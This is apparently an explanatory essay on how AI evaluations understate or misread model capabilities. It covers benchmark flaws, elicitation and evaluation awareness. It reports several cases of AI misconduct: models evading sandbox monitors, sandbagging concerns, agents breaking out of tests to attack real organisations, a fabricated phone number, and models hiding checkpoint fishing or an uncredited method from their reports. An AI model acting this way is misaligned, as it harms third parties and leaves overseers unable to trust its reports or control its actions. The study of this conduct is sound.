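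This is weaker evidence of a jump than it may seem. Even if the trend holds, each record-setting model has a 5 percent chance of landing above the interval. Models set about seven records a year between September 2024 and June 2026, so the chance of at least one landing above it in a year is about 30 percent (1 − 0.95⁷). The evidence for a jump became stronger on November 17, when Epoch AI reported that another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied the new record.

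The apparent size of a gain also depends on the starting date. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model in the September data had beaten it, although the trend had passed 165 by then. Someone who looked at the index in late August could have reported a slowdown. From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, about twice what the trend predicted, but part of that gain made up for the slow summer.

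The forecast predicted the level that models reached in November fairly well. The gain beyond the forecast probably reflects mostly better models, because changing how one test works has a limited effect on an index that combines many. But Epoch AI recalculates the index as data come in, so a November score and a September trend may not be on exactly the same scale.

The earlier change in rate, in 2024, is better established because many more models have followed it. Epoch AI reported this acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such tight limits. The size of a change in rate can therefore depend on the test's limits as well as on the model.

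A trend line through the records can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's models set most of the records after the first change, so the second was not immediately obvious in the combined trend.

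The timing of the second break matters for explaining it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thought that help from AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but it cited no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic had instead benefited later from the same change in training that had sped up OpenAI. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different sets of models and shows that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate. A one-time jump would be no reason to expect another, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the faster pace could continue.

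### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Companies usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the company rewards it for things like solving problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining, so lower is better.

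OpenAI published its own record of this loss on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their losses and use them to set shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms and are averaged over pieces of text, the typical probability that a model gave the correct next piece rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47 percent (*e*⁻⁰·⁹⁹, *e*⁻⁰·⁹¹ and *e*⁻⁰·⁷⁶).

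*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the increase at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

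The setup is unlikely to explain this break, because the text stayed the same and the measurement involves no tools or partial credit. The models probably did begin improving at prediction much faster, though newer ones may also have trained on more material that resembled OpenAI's code. The cause could still be fairly ordinary: gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, much of the steep fall would be catching up, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

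Anthropic's record fits this explanation fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels aren't directly comparable.

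Loss and general capability do not always move together. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan explains does not affect pretraining loss. At 14 points a year, the gain equals more than a year and a half of progress, and someone who tracked only loss would have missed it.

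In early 2026, by contrast, the loss began falling much faster, but METR found no break at that time in Epoch AI's index or in its own. As a possible explanation, its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. A company could improve its models' predictions while making less progress on that second ability, and its overall scores would stay near the trend.

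People might have used the loss record to anticipate the year's advances in mathematics, but outsiders could not see it until nine months after the break. OpenAI also could not have used it to predict which ability would come next. Pachocki now expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, without saying which ones. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, but would take almost three years at the old rate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether gw is right about the backlog.

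### Famous problems in mathematics

The clearest sudden change of 2026 was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI models resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The rate rose from an average of less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems.

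Counts of solved problems can mislead if the list or the number of attempts changes. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some years earlier and nobody had updated the list. djbinder's count is harder to dismiss because the problems were well known and many capable people had already tried to solve them.

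The number of attempts matters for interpreting OpenAI's announcement of October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 percent of the problems it had posed. In an earlier announcement, it had given a success rate of 45 percent. OpenAI may have chosen harder problems the second time, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model had become much worse.

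The change seems to have come mainly from the models rather than from more computing. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At $1,000 each, trying all of djbinder's top 100 problems would have cost $100,000, which the leading companies could easily have afforded a year earlier. This comparison is rough, because some of the most important results took far more computing than usual. The models also did more than find counterexamples to conjectures, which made up only 21 percent of the October results.

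A mathematical proof is also a long task that one bad step can ruin. A model that becomes only somewhat more reliable at each step, or better at finding its own mistakes, might go from producing almost no important proofs to producing dozens. From June to November, Epoch AI's index rose by less than 12 points, while the rate of major results in mathematics rose more than sixtyfold. Naval aircraft followed a similar pattern, improving fairly steadily until they could suddenly do something that mattered.

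Evaluations gave only a little warning. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces the institute's set of unsolved problems for tracking AI's progress in mathematics, says that by July 2026 AI had already made important contributions to research on its own. On August 1, Willison (2026) described ten results from an unreleased OpenAI model that cost less than $2,000 each, and noted that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. A discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI put the success rate at "probably at most 1%-5%" and noted that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's set. Two months later OpenAI released its 372 results.

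Many experts had not expected the gain. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the October results, which included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3

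ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

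The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the setup, because the model was the same. The rise from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent on the standard setup must come mainly from newer models. Their developers may have trained them on similar environments after the test became public, which would improve their scores more than their general ability to learn. The published scores do not show how much of the gain came from such training.

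The scale probably made the rise look steeper too. The foundation builds its tests from tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so the first scores are low by design. A test of efficiency can also give a very low score to a model that succeeds slowly. Suppose a test divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the model needs, and squares the result. A model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 would score 1 percent, even if it finished every game. If it cut its moves to 20, it would score 25 percent. A tester who also recorded how many games the model finished would know from the start that it could play.

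In March, a near-zero score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't show how close the models were to succeeding. The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, was a better guide. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. By the summer of 2026, results on ARC-AGI-3 also showed progress. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of other models on the test. But anyone who planned around the standard score in November would still have underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 30 points.

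## Why can an AI evaluation understate what a model can do?

The same OpenAI model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the setups differed. Every evaluation measures a model together with the instructions, tools, time and grading that people chose for it. One bad choice can hide an ability the model has, and testers may not notice, because a model that had no chance to use an ability can get the same zero as a model that lacks it.

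### Getting a model to try

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, such as by rewording a request, adding tools or training the model further. Sometimes a few sentences are enough, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows. A researcher asked the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to attack weakened versions of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's private data. Standard AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge how strong the full cipher is.

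At first the model would not work on the problem, replying that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and that there was nothing easy left to find. The researcher answered that models tended to assume the task was impossible and so did not try. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas and soon found some for the six-round version of AES. The researcher moved it on to seven rounds and, over the next three days, sent only three more messages of any substance. These contained no cryptography and told the model to stop looking for simple attacks and not to switch to another cipher. The model eventually made the best known attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still far too slow to use and does not work on full AES.

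In its first reply, the model gave a confident explanation of why nobody could solve the problem, but that explanation was poor evidence of what the model could do. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure.

Refusals on safety grounds can also hide a capability from testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program tracked their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results from 凤凰网科技, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped from the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time. Earlier models did so less than 15 percent of the time.

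If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the success rate for Mythos 5.2 would have been about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45), and most of the improvement could have gone unnoticed. The 16 percent better reflects what this version does when someone simply asks, but the 45 percent success rate when it didn't refuse matters more if a user gets around the refusals or a later version refuses less often.

The naval counterpart is the carrier *Langley*, which seemed to land planes about as fast as any carrier could until Reeves changed how its crew worked.

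### What $100,000 bought

The same Anthropic project shows how much a model's results can depend on its budget. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition for new American standards, where it survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher then had several copies of Mythos Preview work on it. They found, developed and checked a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For the small version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and HAWK was not yet in use.

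The researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, helped mostly by advising the copies on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. Luck may also have helped. Two copies considered the key idea, and the first rejected it as unworkable before the second found a way to use it, so a test with a single copy could have ended with that rejection.

A tester with a small budget is especially likely to miss a rare success. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $200 and has a 1 in 500 chance of working. A tester who pays for ten attempts has a 98 percent chance of seeing only failures (0.998¹⁰). One who spends $100,000 can make 500 attempts and has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. In the attack on HAWK, the copies exchanged messages and built on each other's work, so their attempts were not separate like these. Extra time may therefore have helped even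 more than this calculation suggests.

Testers seldom spend this much on one task because they usually have many to cover. On July 20, 2026, eight days before Anthropic announced the HAWK result, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 cipher-breaking tasks. At $100,000 a task, testing one model on all of them would cost $19.1 million. An attacker can spend the same $100,000 on a single target. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength ones. The set came too late to warn anyone about HAWK, since Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June.

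Checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Mythos Preview needed a week to find its attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. A tester without a month available might leave out problems like the AES one, even though they reveal the most about a model's upper limit.

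The Navy similarly cut a test short in Problem V, which ended just before *Langley*'s pilots were due to search once more.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A model can also fail a test despite completing the task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model has not seen.

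OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. The company picked problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 tries, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Most often, the tests required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that wrote a working fix but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

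The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16 percent of the full set. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best model had scored 80.9 percent, so its apparent 19-point shortfall may have been only a few points.

But other errors pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the software's later release notes. Bad tests could therefore lower a score while memory raised it, and nobody could tell from the score which error was larger.

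OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some rejected correct work, while others let incomplete repairs pass. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70 percent, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of them through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

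Newport's early rules on repairing flight decks had the same effect as an overly strict test because they kept carriers out of battles they might have rejoined.

### Abilities the test never asks for

Before the work on HAWK, Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could find programming errors in encryption software. An evaluation built around such errors would have missed the model's more disruptive ability to find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The attack on HAWK used a weakness of this kind, which would remain even if every programmer had followed the design perfectly. Someone who saw only the software results could have concluded that careful programming was enough protection.

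Testers sometimes deliberately leave out a route for safety. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given models internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1 it had resumed most of its work.

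AISI had good reason to do this, since a test should not harm strangers. But attackers still have internet access. If a model has fewer tools in a test than an attacker would give it, its score may understate what it can do, and the gap will be largest on tasks that depend on outside information. A fully closed test would also have hidden what happened in those nine runs.

The Fleet Problems were unrealistic for American submarine crews because safety limits kept them from diving deep and the exercises did not include a long war on merchant shipping.

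### Old tests with no room at the top

A test cannot record much progress once models get nearly everything right. Models already scored above 90 percent on popular tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a broad exam in academic subjects, so the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors wrote a much harder one called Humanity's Last Exam. They introduced it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in January 2026.

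Near the top of a test's scoring range, steady improvement looks like a slowdown. If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, scores might go from 90 to 95 to 97.5 percent, so the gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5. The test also can't show whether the latest model could answer questions far harder than those on the test.

Faulty questions further lower the highest score a model can reach. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Someone who trusted the benchmark might have thought that models' programming ability was leveling off. OpenAI did the audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

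Yarnell's first raid on Oahu in 1932 had this kind of ceiling. Every plane returned safely, so a stronger air group could not have done better.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, warns that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

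A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may not change its behavior. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behavior when it audited transcripts of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read some of the model's internal states, for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found such cases in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how the choices changed or by how much. That is a serious gap, because a model that notices a test and only adds a polite remark is not a problem for the tester.

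Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that harmful covert behavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. An evaluation of a model's tendencies could therefore make it look safer than it is. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company also found that o3 and later models reasoned more about the test situation as it trained them to be more capable, so developers may increase such reasoning without intending to.

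A model that recognizes a test of its abilities might try harder, which would do the tester no harm. Recognizing the test would lower the model's score only if the model held back. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". It worries them because the leading developers tie their safeguards to thresholds that rely partly on tests of dangerous abilities, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains. A model that hid such an ability could reach the public with too little protection.

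There is much less evidence that models deliberately underperform on their own than that they notice tests. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarizes AISI's findings from December 2025. Models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but the institute had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Those findings are now a year old. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

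Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. A model that can solve such problems without writing anything down can presumably also suspect it is being tested without mentioning it.

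The Navy's ships offer no counterpart, since a carrier could not know that anyone was testing it, although its crew always did.

### Best performance and reliable performance

A tester who tries hard to avoid a miss can end up with a false alarm. She might run a model hundreds of times and report the best result as what the model can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's best performance can be from its most dependable performance in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

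The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. Much of that drop follows from arithmetic. If mistakes are random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

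Kelly and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the same questions for 12 of the models. All 12 scored between 98.5 and 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, but between 18.6 and 92.4 percent when they had to succeed every time. The lenient scoring made a mediocre model look almost as good as the best one. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

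Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, and they favored mistakes that would look absurd, so these figures do not measure how often models fail at ordinary work. Their results do show that a model can have an ability and still fail when a user relies on it.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can recognize a correct answer. An attacker knows that an attack on HAWK works when it recovers a key, so a thousand earlier failures would cost only money. But someone who asks a model to read 500 labels without looking at them herself needs it to be right every time. Yarnell made a similar complaint about exercises that ended after a single flight.

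### What novices could do in a laboratory

Even a reliable model may be of little use to the person using it. This matters in biology, where developers worry that a model could help someone with no training make a dangerous organism. A written exam can test what the model knows, but not whether a beginner can carry out its advice in a lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A prediction of a large benefit based only on the models' knowledge would have been a false alarm, at least for those models and tasks. Similarly, the flight-deck cruiser had looked promising in Newport's war games because players never had to build one.

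A trial can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. If this trial had two equal groups of about 76 people, and half the novices without AI succeeded, the observed success rates would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it would probably have missed a modest one, such as a true improvement from 50 to 60 percent.

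The models have also changed a great deal. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year implies that the best models gained about 20 points on its index between mid-2025 and November 2026, although the index measures general ability, not how much a model helps with laboratory work. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

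We can't tell from a company's decision about a threshold how much a beginner in a laboratory would gain from its model. The trial by Hong and colleagues could measure this, but it tested models that are now well over a year old, so it offers little reassurance about the models people use today.

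## How could an AI evaluation be designed to find what nobody predicted?

Writers who compare aircraft carriers with AI usually want to advise armed forces on adopting AI. Daniels (2023), in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, argues that the Navy learned so much from its experiments partly because it had one likely enemy and one ocean in mind. He wants the Pentagon to test AI in similarly specific scenarios, and he warns against war games that assume AI will perform consistently.

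He also says the comparison is limited because the carrier was one kind of ship in one service, while AI has uses in every service and private companies lead its development. His longer study, for The Andrew W. Marshall Papers, found that in the near term AI would probably help complete an older change in warfare, the pairing of sensors with precision weapons, before starting a new one. The policy group ARI recommends war games like Newport's to prepare American leaders for wars fought with AI.

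Nobody seems to have published a study applying lessons from the carrier exercises to testing AI models for unexpected abilities, so the four designs below are inferences from the naval record. Some AI evaluations already use parts of them.

### An opponent who can change the plan

In many AI evaluations, testers build a target in advance, and it doesn't change in response to the model's attacks. A model that finds one weakness can use it in every run, so testers never learn how the model would cope if that weakness were fixed. Commanders in the Fleet Problems, by contrast, faced an opponent who could respond. According to CIMSEC, planners also often left the Blue side badly short of forces and likely to lose. This gave officers a good chance to see where their plans failed.

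An AI evaluation modeled on the fleet exercises could use an isolated copy of a hospital's computer network with invented patients. One team attacks it for two weeks with the new model's help. Another team keeps the hospital's services running and defends them with the tools real hospitals have. The defenders can repair software, change passwords or set traps at any time. They do not know when the attack will start, so they cannot prepare for it the way the garrison on Oahu did in 1932. Observers record what each team did and judge the damage separately. The teams then swap roles, and they run some exercises with last year's model to distinguish the new model's contribution from the attackers' own skill.

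The most useful result would be what happens after the first break-in. Suppose two models get into the network on the first day. The defenders close the hole and keep the first model out for the rest of the game, but the second keeps finding new ways in. A test against a fixed target would give both models the same score, though only the second makes existing defenses much less useful.

Testers would need to play several games, because chance could decide any one of them. A rain squall helped *Saratoga* raid the canal in 1929, and one tired defender could just as easily decide a game between two teams of people. If the attackers never got far enough to try the ability in question, testers could restart the game from a later position and report that result separately.

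### Helping today's model past its weak steps

In war games at Newport, relaxed rules gave students better aircraft than the fleet had. Testers can similarly give a model help that it currently lacks. They first let it attempt a long task alone and note where it fails. Then they repeat the task, each time supplying one thing it lacked, such as a better tool, a larger budget or an expert's answer to a single step. If one kind of help raises the score sharply, testers should watch for a new model that no longer needs it.

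Having an expert supply one step of a task can separate models that look similarly weak on their own. Suppose one model gets four steps of a five-step task right 90 percent of the time but the fifth only 2 percent of the time, so it completes the whole task in about 1.3 percent of attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.02). Another gets each step right 40 percent of the time and completes the task in about 1 percent of attempts (0.4⁵). If an expert supplies the step the first model usually fails, its success rate rises to 66 percent. Supplying any one step raises the second model's rate to only 2.6 percent.

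OpenAI did something similar with ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games. With the official setup, its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3 percent on the public games. The company then turned on two settings from its own products, one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that condenses a long history so that the model can continue. The score rose to 38.3 percent with only about a sixth as much output, which showed that much of the model's apparent weakness had come from losing track of its own work.

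The higher score was a better warning of later progress, but it was still far too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports a score of 99.9 percent. The tests may have used different setups or sets of games, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Giving a model help can also show that a weakness has more than one cause. Epoch AI tests models on the card game Earthborne Rangers, in which they have to take notes and learn from their own mistakes. Its researchers gave three models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models reached only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives and stayed well below an expert, who reached 20. A new model that only knew more about strategy would therefore probably not do much better.

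### Behavior that nobody scored

Some of the Navy's most dependable findings, such as how much slow auxiliary ships held back the fleet, had little to do with who won the exercises. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for findings of this kind in AI tests by giving a model a few long, realistic tasks and reading the full record of what it did.

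In a first trial, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent had needed help five times, but only once because of its own mistake, when it lost track of login details it already had.

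The logs also recorded two behaviors that a score for the finished app would have missed. The agent fabricated a phone number for Apple's form. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number instead of asking for one. While waiting for Apple's review, the agent also found, unprompted, a cheaper way to check on the review's progress, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

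A much more serious example came in July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, but its most important finding was that the models would attack a real company while working on an assigned task.

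OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. It later understood, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had turned to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. METR (2026) found a similar tendency more widely in its June progress report. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, though METR knew of none that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

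Once testers have seen a behavior, they can start to measure it. OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a test based on one incident may miss other ways of overstepping. It could also miss behavior that occurs at a low rate. If OpenAI ran 100 trials, a model that overstepped 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰).

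Testers could look for behavior that nobody has seen yet by giving a model a task lasting several days, with more time, money and tools than it needs. An automated monitor would watch the run and stop it if the model tried to leave the test. Afterwards, two people who had not been told the model's score would each list everything that surprised them, such as new abilities, shortcuts and invented facts. The testers would then design a separate test for anything on either list that might matter.

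Kapoor and colleagues note that the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read even 100 million tokens, which is roughly 75 million words. Software would have to do most of the first reading, and it could miss things too. Kapoor and colleagues therefore published their logs for others to examine.

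### Can a model reinvent a method it has never seen?

A test of invention needs some way to judge ideas its designers have not had. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. To judge their methods, it compared them with a human one from a paper published too recently for either model to have seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

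Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. It could choose any approach, and a method better than the human one would have scored above 100 percent, so the test did not limit the models to what its designers expected.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods within the model's existing knowledge. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

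Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. While working, Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 3 points above the true level. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. A reviewer who read only the reports could have raised a false alarm.

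Epoch AI also checked whether the models would succeed if they already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human paper in training, and it scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying so. Its result was still worse than the original, and so was Fable 5's when researchers gave it the paper. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out. This is fairly strong evidence about one invention, but the models might have done better with another.

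A test of this kind stops working once new models have been trained on the paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports a similar study that avoided this problem by using the central questions of two unpublished papers. Agents worked for six days with thousands of dollars of computing, and the unpublished papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both pieces of research. The graders knew the subject extremely well, though they may have preferred their own approach.

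### Writing the predictions down first

Officers could interpret the 1929 canal raid as a warning or as a reckless use of a valuable ship, partly because nobody had to say beforehand what result would change his mind. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a compiler that Anthropic's models built in 2026. A compiler translates programming code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Both descriptions could be true, so neither side had to admit it was wrong.

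Before an evaluation starts, testers could give ten skeptics and ten enthusiasts a list of possible results and ask them to write down a probability for each. The list should include "something important that is not on this list". If important unlisted results occurred far more often than the forecasters expected, that would show they had underestimated how much they did not know.

The testers can then measure surprise. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so a less likely event is more surprising. Suppose a skeptic gives a model a 2 percent chance of matching at least half of a human invention's gain, and an enthusiast gives it 60 percent:

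| Result | Skeptic's surprise | Enthusiast's surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds | 5.6 bits | 0.7 bits |
| The model fails | 0.03 bits | 1.3 bits |

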